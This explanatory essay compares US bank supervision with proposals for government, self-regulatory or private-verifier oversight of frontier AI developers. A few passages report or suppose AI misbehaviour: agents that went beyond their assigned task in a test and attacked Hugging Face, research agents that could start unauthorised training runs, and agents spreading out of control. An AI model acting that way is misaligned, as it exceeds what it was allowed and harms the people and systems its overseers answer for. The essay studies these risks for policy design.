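# Bank supervision as a model for overseeing frontier AI developers

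## What bank supervision is

Bank supervision is the oversight of individual banks by officials who can obtain inside information and judge what must change, as well as enforce written rules. Examiners read a bank's loan files, test its controls and question its managers. When they find a weakness, they press the bank to fix it, often before the bank has broken any rule. In the United States, they judge whether managers are running the bank prudently, under a broad legal standard called "safety and soundness". This prudential oversight aims to keep a firm from failing or causing wider harm, rather than to protect consumers or keep markets competitive. Several authors have proposed that governments oversee the developers of the most capable AI systems in much the same way.

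### Regulation and supervision

People often use the two words interchangeably, but they name different activities. A regulation is a general written rule. Congress passes a law, an agency drafts a rule under it, the public comments, and from then on every bank of the relevant kind must, for example, draw a minimum share of its funding from its owners. Supervision deals with one bank at a time. An examiner may conclude that a particular bank is expanding too fast into a kind of lending its staff do not understand, and tell its managers so, although no rule caps the growth. Most such communications have no binding legal force, and banks usually act on them anyway, according to the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*

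Tarullo finds bank supervision distinctive because examiners judge practices that no rule addresses. Examiners also go inside banks to check whether they are following the rules, but he counts that part of their work as ordinary enforcement. Workplace-safety officers and building inspectors also go inside firms to check compliance, so this access does not set supervision apart.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of the country's bank supervisors, has changed how it describes supervision. In the 1954 edition of its public handbook, supervisors required managers to correct unsound practices and even advised small banks. The 2021 edition presents the work mainly as checking compliance. The historian Sean Vanatta drew this comparison at the launch of *Private Finance, Public Power* (2025), the history of US bank supervision he wrote with the legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown. Brookings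 published the transcript as *The History of Bank Supervision in America and the Road Ahead* (2025). Supervision itself may have changed less than these descriptions suggest. The 2021 edition also names the "safe and sound functioning" of banks as an aim, in a passage that Tarullo quotes, and Vanatta acknowledged that the Fed might be doing as much as ever and describing it more modestly.

### How banks fail, and who pays

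A bank takes deposits, which customers can withdraw whenever they like, and lends the money to borrowers who repay it over years.

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and that the bank does not have to pay back. It absorbs losses. A bank with $100 of loans and other assets might owe its depositors $90 and have $10 of capital. If $6 of the loans go bad, the owners' stake shrinks to $4 and the depositors lose nothing. If $12 go bad, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. (Bankers speak of "holding" capital, which makes it sound like cash in a vault. It is really a measure of how much the bank can lose before its creditors start losing too.)

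Liquidity is the ability to pay out cash when people ask for it. Even if all its loans were good, the same bank could be unable to pay out $30 in an afternoon, because it cannot demand early repayment of a thirty-year mortgage. It would have to sell assets quickly for less than they are worth, and the loss on each sale would come out of the $10. A cash shortage can therefore make a solvent bank insolvent within days.

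Depositors know this, so each has a reason to withdraw early if they expect others to withdraw. When many do so at once, the result is a bank run, which can bring down a bank that was sound the week before. Deposit insurance removes most of the motive because a government-backed fund promises to repay depositors, up to a set limit, if the bank fails. Depositors with more than the limit can still lose money, and their withdrawals were central to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023.

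Deposit insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to ask what a bank does with their money, so they will fund a reckless bank as readily as a careful one. Tarullo says moral hazard also comes from the emergency loans that banks can get from the Federal Reserve and from the widespread belief that the government will always rescue the largest banks.

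Moral hazard is one of the two usual reasons for overseeing banks. The other is that a bank's failure harms people other than its owners, and the owners don't count that harm when they decide how much risk to take. The bank's creditors may go unpaid and fail in turn. Depositors may flee similar banks, as they did in 2023, when two other sizeable US banks failed after Silicon Valley Bank. When a failing bank sells assets in a hurry, their prices fall, and other firms that must value the same assets at market prices show losses. If enough banks weaken together, sound businesses and households cannot borrow, which deepens a recession. Tarullo cites considerable evidence that a full financial crisis leaves an economy permanently smaller than it would otherwise have been.

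Governments could remove nearly all of this risk by allowing banks to own only government bonds. Such banks could still offer checking accounts, but they could not lend to people buying houses or starting companies. Every system of bank oversight therefore allows some chance of bank failure so that banks can lend.

### A bank that meets every rule

Bank rules are hard to write because nobody can observe a bank's chance of failing. Tarullo contrasts this with environmental regulation, where an agency can measure what comes out of a plant's chimney and set a limit on it. No agency could enforce a rule that banks run at most a 1% risk of failure. Bank regulators instead set limits on things they can measure, chiefly capital and liquidity, and hope that these track the risk.

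Capital rules do this with risk weights. They multiply each type of asset by a percentage that reflects how risky regulators think it is, and set the minimum capital as a share of the weighted total. An asset with a weight of zero requires no capital. The first international capital rules gave a weight of zero to credit lines (promises to lend up to a given sum whenever the customer asks) that ran for a year or less, and a weight of 50% to longer ones.

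Suppose the bank with $100 of assets and $10 of capital has also promised its business customers $50 on credit lines that run for 364 days. The rules require no capital against those promises, so the bank complies in full until the customers draw the money, but it is already unsafe. If a recession comes and they draw the whole $50, the bank must find the cash at a bad moment. It then has $150 of assets on the same $10 of capital, and a third of those assets are loans to firms that have just run short of money.

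The figures are invented, but a high share of credit lines did come to run for just under a year. The public could not see this, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed and reported it. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed charges on all committed lines, whatever their length. Tarullo reports, only as hearsay, that some banks now write lines that are formally "uncommitted" while quietly assuring customers that the money will be there.

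The same gap can open even when a bank isn't gaming anything. The risk weight on a mortgage is based on the assumption that somebody competent checked whether the borrower could pay. The capital charge on a trading portfolio may depend on the bank's own mathematical model, which may be wrong. An outside investor who sees a total for "commercial real estate loans" can't tell from it how carefully the bank made them, and poor loans can perform well for years until a shock exposes them. Banks can also change their business unusually fast. A manufacturer needs time to retool, but a bank can move money into a new kind of lending almost at once.

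Supervisors exist to see into that gap. How much they should do about what they find is less settled, because Congress has never specified how safe it wants banks to be. Tarullo argues that the rules now reflect society's choice between more credit and fewer bank failures, and that supervisors should stop banks from undermining that choice, deliberately or not. He thinks supervisors should not use their discretion to raise the requirements informally, though they have to make the trade-off themselves where no rule applies. Conti-Brown and Vanatta doubt that supervision has ever had one purpose. They recall an exchange between Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted supervisors to act like police on the beat, and William Dudley, then head of the New York Fed, who thought of them as fire wardens. They believe the institution has room for both. Their account probably better describes how supervisors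 have behaved, but Tarullo's has the practical advantage of offering a way to judge whether a supervisor has done too much or too little.

### The agencies

Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the remaining state-chartered banks. State governments also have their own bank supervisors.

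Nobody designed this division of labour as a whole, and most countries that borrowed American methods of supervision did not copy it. The division produces differences in outlook between the agencies. *The Politics of Bank Supervision*, American Affairs' review of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's book, describes one from the 1930s. The Fed's chair, Marriner Eccles, wanted examiners to encourage lending when the economy needed it, while Leo Crowley of the FDIC, whose insurance fund had much to lose from risky loans and little to gain, wanted them to discourage risk at all times.

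In the United Kingdom, the prudential supervisor is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. A separate body, the Financial Conduct Authority, oversees how firms treat their customers. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks, and national authorities supervise the smaller ones within the same system.

### From 1863 to the rules after 2008

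Some American states were examining banks in the early 1800s. Federal supervision began with the National Banking Act of 1863, which led to the creation of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The OCC's founders hoped that examiners would root out fraud and guide bankers towards prudent lending, but examiners travelled on horseback and could not visit often, and some were corrupt. The law also gave the Comptroller few ways to put pressure on a bank. He could close one that broke the statute, but this was so drastic that he often chose forbearance, which means not taking action that the facts would justify. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta, the management of financial risk gradually returned to the bankers over the rest of the century.

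The panic of 1907 led Congress to create the Federal Reserve, which could lend to banks in trouble. The turning point in Conti-Brown and Vanatta's history is March 1933. With runs spreading across the country, Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank two days after taking office. Many reopened about a week later, and depositors queued to put money back in. Historians usually credit Roosevelt's radio address for the depositors' return. Conti-Brown and Vanatta add that the government could tell sound banks from unsound ones so quickly only because examiners had been collecting information on them for years. Congress set up the FDIC the same year, and from then on the federal government covered losses that banks could not.

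Supervisors gained their milder powers later. In 1966 Congress let the agencies order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. In 1978 it added fines and required a uniform system of examination, from which the agencies developed the CAMELS ratings. Capital rules became binding only in 1985; until then, capital ratios were guidelines for deciding when to look more closely at a bank. After the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, Congress required the agencies to step in as a bank's capital fell. After 2008, new rules required large banks, among other things, to keep minimum levels of liquidity, undergo tests of whether they could survive a severe recession, and plan for their own orderly failure. According to Conti-Brown, members of Congress habitually respond to a crisis by berating the supervisors for failing and then passing a law that gives them more discretion.

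### Frontier AI developers and their present oversight

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Legislators need a more precise definition, and New York's law, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards it will apply at which thresholds. New York requires a large developer's framework to cover, among other things, how the developer decides whether to release a model and how it protects the model from theft.

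In late 2026, the binding US rules aimed specifically at frontier AI developers are state laws. Since January, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027 with a 72-hour reporting deadline and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office in charge is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the lawyer Jonathan Tam's *United States*. Federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review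 the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, though the Federal Trade Commission is separately investigating several developers under existing law. On 3 December, the White House announced target dates of the end of the year for having an outside auditor and 31 January for each board committee's first meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports mandatory nationwide, but none has become law, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects state laws to keep setting the baseline even after the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce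 serious risks.

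## Who proposes supervising AI developers, and the rival designs

### Proposals for a government supervisor

One argument for supervision concerns how legal duties for AI developers are written. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues compared specific rules with broad principles. A rule might require developers to test each model for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure, while a principle might require only that their systems be safe and secure. Rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer, but somebody has to judge whether a particular company's practices meet them. They recommended starting mainly with principles, with regulators and third parties closely monitoring compliance, and expected the regime to become more rule-based over time.

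Their advice rested on seven assumptions. Supervision depends most on the assumption that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. This is plausible when the practices are sloppy. An official who couldn't design a good test for bioweapons knowledge might still notice that a company had skipped half of its own test. But judging practices that are careful and still mistaken may take as much expertise as writing the rules.

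In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes a statute that would forbid companies to do certain things, such as training a model with more than a threshold amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. Banking works similarly, since a company needs a charter before it can take deposits. Supervised developers would send public servants regular reports on their activities, safety measures and test results. The supervisors could ask for more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They could learn of a jump in capability before the public did, and see how a developer was using its own unreleased systems.

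At first they would use this information for fairly mild measures, such as giving informal guidance and sharing good safety practices among developers. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. Wills wants governments to hold off on rigid rules while officials learn. He concedes that the scheme leaves those officials a lot of room to make mistakes. They may use their discretion arbitrarily, slow useful innovation, or defer to an industry that could pay them far more. Their remit may gradually expand. Companies may not know how to comply, and a supervisor that holds developers' secrets is a target for hackers.

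Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would reserve supervision for cases where no other approach can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He believes frontier AI meets all three conditions. The first is the easiest to dispute, because advocates of the rival designs claim they can achieve much the same ends by other means, and there is little experience with AI developers to settle the matter.

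A supervisor with all these powers might still visit only once a year. In the most intensive form of supervision, the supervisor receives information continuously, through daily or weekly reports and perhaps live feeds from the company's own monitoring systems, and assigns each company a dedicated team of officials. This is expensive, so it makes sense only where there are few companies to watch and an accident could do great harm. The officials don't need permanent desks at the company, and British bank supervisors mostly work without them.

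Proposals from 2026 borrow more openly from banking. In May, the Wharton School professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) argued for a bank-style supervisor in the Wall Street Journal. Conti-Brown also co-wrote the history of bank supervision described earlier. The two prefer their model to an agency that approves products one at a time, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs, and to product-safety laws passed by Congress. Industry fees could fund the supervisor. Its leaders would need Senate confirmation and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would be partly protected from day-to-day political pressure.

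These details come from *Experts Everywhere*, a blog post that quotes the article to attack it. The blogger objects that federal examiners were already stationed inside First Republic and other banks that collapsed in 2023, and missed an elementary mistake. The blogger also thinks that experts should advise the government's decision makers rather than make the decisions themselves, and that Washington cannot keep AI secrets safe from Chinese spies or its own leakers. The worry about secrets deserves the most weight, because Wills raises it himself and a stolen frontier model could do more damage than a leaked loan file. Supervisors could reduce the risk by inspecting models at the developer's offices without taking copies away.

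Chris Hughes (2026), a co-founder of Facebook, offers a more detailed plan in *AI Companies Need "Close Supervision"*, which the newspaper Al Bayan carried in Arabic. He welcomes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's promise to give outside experts desks inside the company, but wants Congress to go further and create an office of AI supervision that could write binding rules. Each frontier developer would have a team of technically trained supervisors from the earliest stages of a model's design. The office would deal only with model safety at first. Hughes thinks lawmakers failed with social media because they were overwhelmed by the range of problems, from teenagers' mental health to misinformation.

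His supervisors would also run stress tests, an idea that Conti-Brown took up in August in Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Companies Be Supervised Like Banks?* (2026). In Hughes's version, a developer would face a scenario it had not seen before, such as an AI system seizing control of a power grid or a payment network, and would have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down. This would be closer to a fire drill than to a bank's stress test, which is a calculation from the bank's accounts. Lead inspectors would move to another company every three years. The OCC lets its lead inspectors stay at one bank for five years, which Hughes considers too long for a field that changes as fast as AI.

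### Regulating the company rather than the model

All these supervisors would oversee companies, whereas legislators have often focused on AI models or their uses. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for laws that apply to a developer because of some fact about the developer itself, and that address its risky activities as a whole. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

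Part of their argument concerns the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training compute was a reasonable proxy for capability as long as models improved through larger training runs. By their account, shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by computing for longer after the user asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

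Training compute is also hard to count. Legislators have to decide whether to include failed runs, or the computation used to produce artificial training data, and a company near the line has an incentive to favour the answers that keep it below. If the law named the dangerous behaviour directly, developers could stay outside it by not looking for that behaviour, and at present most of what the public knows about it comes from developers who look. Annual spending is easier to track, and the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of models.

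Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also create a serious risk by using a highly capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge about pathogens together with a weak model that has it. They think developers are more like banks than drug makers, because a drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

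Supervision requires some form of entity-based regulation, because an examiner who judges how well managers control their risks needs a company to examine and the right to keep returning. A regulator that only approves models finishes its work once it approves or refuses a model. But a legislature could adopt entity-based regulation without supervision, for example by requiring only that companies publish a report. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties to impose.

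A system that supervises whole developers can still use a test based on their models to decide which developers to cover. Wills proposes a compute threshold for this purpose, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider this combination. New York's law also mixes tests based on models with tests based on developers.

### A FINRA for AI

The main rival to a government supervisor is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Despite the term "self-regulatory," brokers must join FINRA, and its rules are legally binding. According to an April 2026 article in Lawfare, FINRA can fine a brokerage, suspend it or permanently put it out of business, and the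 firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court.

In June 2026, the president created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators (Hoover Institution, 2026). According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in the House. Google's proposal that month adopted the FINRA structure under the name "FARO".

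In July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

This chronology comes from *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas, who had himself proposed an SRO in April, attributes some of the interest to the government's improvisation. The Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations then ended both restrictions.

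Thomas thinks the make-up of the board may matter more than anything else in the design. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants a similar independent majority. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* describes a board with a seat for every member firm. In Thomas's July design, developers instead elect their representatives jointly, which makes it harder for one company to push through rules that mainly hurt its competitors. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independents and the industry governors. Thomas believes this would produce governors the industry respects, but it would also let the industry block any independent it expected to be troublesome.

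The SRO's technical staff would draft rules, with help from employees on loan from the developers. To keep the SRO from writing one undemanding set of rules and then stopping, the government agency could order it to propose a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the proposal was inadequate. A separate enforcement staff would audit how each developer chooses data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's employees would use them. Wills gives much the same work to public servants.

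Even with an SRO, the government would still have to build expertise. In Thomas's scheme, the agency overseeing the SRO would approve its budget and every rule, hear appeals, decide which companies count as frontier developers, and examine the SRO itself. The agency would also write the rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some of this is legally required, because a private body's rules cannot bind companies without government approval.

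The same problem arises with punishment. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* reports that in 2024 a federal appeals court objected to letting FINRA expel a member before the SEC reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge to its powers. Thomas doubts that the SEC could do the job for AI, because it has no technical staff or security clearances for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He would build the agency out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that already evaluates frontier models.

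### Licensed private verifiers

In another design, the government sets the standard, or the outcome it wants, and licenses several private firms, called verifiers, to check whether developers meet it. Each developer hires one verifier, whereas all developers must join the same SRO, which makes rules as well as checking compliance. Verifiers compete for customers, much as accounting firms compete to audit companies. Competition might lead them to invent better tests, but it might also lead developers to shop for the most lenient verifier. The licensing agency would have to notice this and withdraw that verifier's licence. Illinois's audits will also rely on outside examiners.

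### Who employs, pays, punishes and answers

Examiners might do similar work under all three designs. The designs differ in whom the examiners work for and who stands behind them.

| | Government supervisor | SRO | Licensed private verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the examiner | A public agency | One private non-profit body that all frontier developers must join | Competing private firms |
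| Who pays | Developers, through fees, or taxpayers | The industry; Thomas would charge providers of computing power | The developer that hires the verifier |
| Who can punish | The agency; Wills would let it delay releases and revoke licences | The SRO for lighter breaches, the agency for major ones | The government, which can act against a developer or a verifier |
| Who answers to the public | The agency's leaders | The agency above the SRO; the SRO's board does so only indirectly | The licensing agency |

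Much of the case for an SRO is about salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Wills hopes that public service and real decision-making power will attract talented people for less. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency every advantage of an SRO, including industry funding and freedom from civil-service pay scales, but says it never has. The bank agencies are a partial counterexample. Fees from banks fund the OCC, and Congress has exempted it from the standard pay scale, though its examiners earn far less than $1 million.

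The proposals also differ on where independence should come from. Thomas says that, after the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He would therefore make the SRO's board independent by letting only the board remove its members. Conti-Brown and Werbach accept presidential control at the top and try to protect the staff below.

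Voters would also have little control over a board that the president cannot control. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, Graham Steele (2026) allows SROs a narrow role but wants democratic oversight to take the lead. The Washington Examiner article favours an SRO but proposes that its mandate expire after five years, during which it would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest developers.

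The worry about a cartel applies more to AI than to finance. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, and no brokerage can expect to dominate it. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten US companies at the AI frontier. Thomas relies on rivalry among them, reasoning that any rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one will always want it enforced. This seems right for rules that burden developers unevenly. But when a rule is a heavy burden for all of them, a handful of companies that meet regularly to discuss it could easily agree that it should be weaker.

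### What governments have adopted by December 2026

The United States has no government supervisor of the kind Wills describes, and Congress has not passed the legislation that Thomas considers essential for a full SRO. Hughes sees the bipartisan Frontier Act as a sign that Congress has begun to consider bank-style supervision, but the act is still a bill. Thomas had suggested that the president could start without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers and giving participants preference for government contracts.

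The White House accord of September is also voluntary, but it leaves more to each company. Each signatory is to have its own outside auditor, so the accord looks more like private verification than like FINRA, though it involves no government licence.

New York has gone furthest in borrowing a bank supervisor's institutions, by putting its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services. But that location alone does not give the office a bank examiner's powers, and the law's central duties are ordinary written rules. To supervise in Wills's sense, the office would also need the authority to inspect a developer's internal operations and demand changes that no rule specifies.

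Federal bank supervisors have begun to examine AI where banks use it. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) describes a guide that the OCC published for its examiners on 4 November. Examiners will ask what a bank's AI system is allowed to do, who is monitoring it, and whether the people reviewing its decisions have the knowledge and the power to reject them. The guide creates no binding standards. It deals with outside AI suppliers through the banks that buy from them. For instance, examiners will check whether a bank's contract requires the supplier to warn it before changing how the AI works.

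## The argument from banks to AI developers

The proposals for a government supervisor rest on a comparison between banks and AI developers. Different writers stress different parts of it, but the full argument makes five claims:

1. Nobody can measure the risk directly, so written rules have to limit stand-ins for it.
2. People outside the company cannot see the risk.
3. The risk can grow quickly between fixed checkpoints, including through models that only the company itself uses.
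4. The companies are few enough, and the stakes high enough, to justify the cost.
5. The benefit outweighs the danger of giving officials wide discretion.

Someone who accepts the rest of the argument could still reject supervision because of the danger of giving supervisors discretion. Banks and AI developers also differ most in this respect.

### Stand-ins for risk

Tarullo points out that an agency can measure the smoke from a factory chimney, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure. Almost the same problem arises with AI, because no agency could check whether a developer runs less than a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. AI laws therefore use proxies, such as training compute or company size, to decide who has to take precautions, and these can go out of date. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall. It has proposed reviewing the legal thresholds at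 least once a year and eventually basing them on what models can do, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

An opponent might answer that AI is more like the chimney. Testers can ask a model to help design a pathogen and have biologists grade the answer, so a law could limit dangerous capabilities directly. But Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape detection, and that new techniques can make a model more dangerous after its release. Capability tests are also only a stand-in for measuring risk, though a better one than compute, because the chance of harm also depends on who can use the model, what its safeguards block and how well the company protects it from theft.

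### What outsiders can see

A frontier developer is as hard to judge from outside as a bank's loan book. Outsiders can try a released model and read what the company publishes, but they cannot see how the model behaved during training, which staff warnings managers overruled, or what the company's unreleased models can do.

Disclosure laws are the obvious alternative. State laws already require safety frameworks, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regular public reports on each developer's overall risk. But a disclosure law has to define in advance what companies must disclose. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents". According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it reported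 a breach in Australia. The unclear scope of the duty may be part of the reason. Khan points to a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. An examiner with access to a company's incident log could read every entry without waiting for a definition.

Private evaluators could read the log too, if the company let them in. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. Hughes notes that Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such decisions to the industry, and observes that Amodei's own company is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection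 matters most when an evaluator finds a problem that is expensive to fix, because an invited evaluator can report the problem but lacks the legal powers needed to make the company deal with it.

Developers may not be able to see the risk either. A bank's staff can open the loan file, but nobody can yet work out everything a model might do from the billions of numbers inside it. AI is a frontier developer's main business, but the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), at the London School of Economics, describes a version of this problem at banks that use AI. The supervisor tries to control the bank, which in turn has to control its AI.

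Supervisors can still examine how a company manages what it doesn't know, for example whether it investigated a strange test result before releasing the model. In *Clinical supervision*, a speech he gave as head of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, Woods (2026) calls this approach "meta-regulation". Supervisors cannot watch everything, so they make sure that the bank's own managers and systems catch problems. But a careful company can train a dangerous model without knowing it, and a supervisor who relies on the company's tests will probably miss the danger too.

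### Between checkpoints

A yearly inspection may come too late for a bank that has changed its business, and AI developers may change even faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the speed of AI progress since the summer as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Companies increasingly use AI systems to help build the next ones, which could speed up progress further.

*Certified Safe* (2024) makes the best case for fixed checkpoints. Developers follow much the same steps when they build a model, so a regulator could require approval at set points, as drug regulators do. Fixed checkpoints should make scrutiny quicker and cheaper. They would also help outsiders see the risk, because companies would have to share safety information to win certification. If a model turned out to be unsafe after release, the regulator could order a recall.

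A pre-release check works only as well as the agency that runs it. In a federal proposal that Khan reviewed, government evaluators would test each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if the evaluators missed their deadline. But Congress could fix these weaknesses by giving the evaluators more staff and stronger powers, and an understaffed supervisor would also miss problems.

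The bigger weakness is that a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes how AI agents doing much of a company's research could start unauthorised training runs or work on weapons of mass destruction. It recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks from such research. Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A check at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

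A regulator could add checkpoints before internal use and before risky tests. Each one would catch more problems but would also bring oversight closer to continuous supervision. Similarly, the OCC has told bank examiners that checking an AI system once may not be enough if updates or new prompts can change how it behaves, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

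### Few companies, high stakes

Salaries are unlikely to be the main obstacle, as a rough calculation shows. If ten developers each had a team of 20 officials, and each official cost $1 million a year, which is Thomas's estimate for a good AI engineer, the teams would cost $200 million a year. Woods cites research that puts the average cost of a financial crisis, even a well-managed one, at around 43% of GDP, or about $13 trillion in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States. If an AI disaster could do as much damage, the teams would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of one by about 1 in 65,000.

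Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Amodei has warned of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from AI agents that spread out of control. To justify their salaries, the teams would need to lower the yearly chance of a $300 billion loss by 1 in 1,500, which still seems achievable. The calculation leaves out what companies would spend responding to supervisors and, more importantly, the value of any useful AI that supervision delayed. Those costs could easily be larger than the salaries.

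The argument can depend less on the number of companies. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model because of the damage it could do to critical software. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, cited an observer who expected several other companies to have the same capability within weeks or months. ARI added that little in existing governance would reliably make the next developer withhold its model too.

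Supervisors could keep raising the threshold so that it covered only the companies at the frontier. Since these companies would usually reach each new danger first, officials would hear about it early and could, for instance, warn the operators of vulnerable software before other companies caught up. The extra time may well be worth $200 million a year, but governments would need other measures for the companies that came later.

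### Officials' discretion

Wills accepts that supervisors may act arbitrarily or give in to the industry. Supervisors could also gradually gain too much control. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials considering restrictions on open models and limiting access to frontier models to selected partners. He thinks they are scrambling to respond to events, not acting maliciously. They often partly reverse their decisions but usually keep some of the new control. A supervisor that could delay any release might add to this build-up of control, and the public might not notice because supervisors usually promise companies confidentiality.

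One answer is that officials already use discretion over AI without any supervision law, as they did when they made Anthropic disable a model. A supervision law could at least require officials to give reasons and let companies appeal. Woods says British bank supervisors work under strict legal limits and courts can review their decisions. Discretion has not obviously ruined banking, either. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025) cites research that more closely supervised banks are safer and just as profitable.

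These safeguards work better when there are rules to compare a decision with. Woods argues that even very powerful supervisors need a rulebook. Without one, banks could reasonably complain that they did not know what the law required, and supervisors might not know either. Supervisors would treat similar banks differently and would be harder for legislators to hold to account. An AI supervisor would face most of these problems from the start.

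### What supervision is for

Tarullo wants supervisors to protect the balance between lending and safety that the rules already strike, and he thinks this makes the system more efficient. If regulators expected every bank to exploit the gaps in a rule, they would have to make the rule stricter for all of them. Supervisors can instead correct only the banks that exploit the gaps, which achieves the same safety with less lost lending. Their demands are also more legitimate when they support a choice that Congress or a public rule-making process has already made.

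In the 1960s, few binding rules governed how banks operated, so bank supervisors effectively set the national balance between lending and safety themselves, through their decisions about particular practices. They very likely did this without any economic analysis of what the best balance would be, and they had few means of enforcing it. Congress has since given supervisors many more powers, but detailed rules now determine most of the balance.

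An AI supervisor would start in much the same position as a bank supervisor in the 1960s. No state law sets an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, and AI has no agreed measure of safety that could serve the same purpose as a capital ratio. Bank regulators set risk weights by studying each type of asset's past performance. Frontier AI has caused few disasters to study, so regulators have little evidence on which to base a number.

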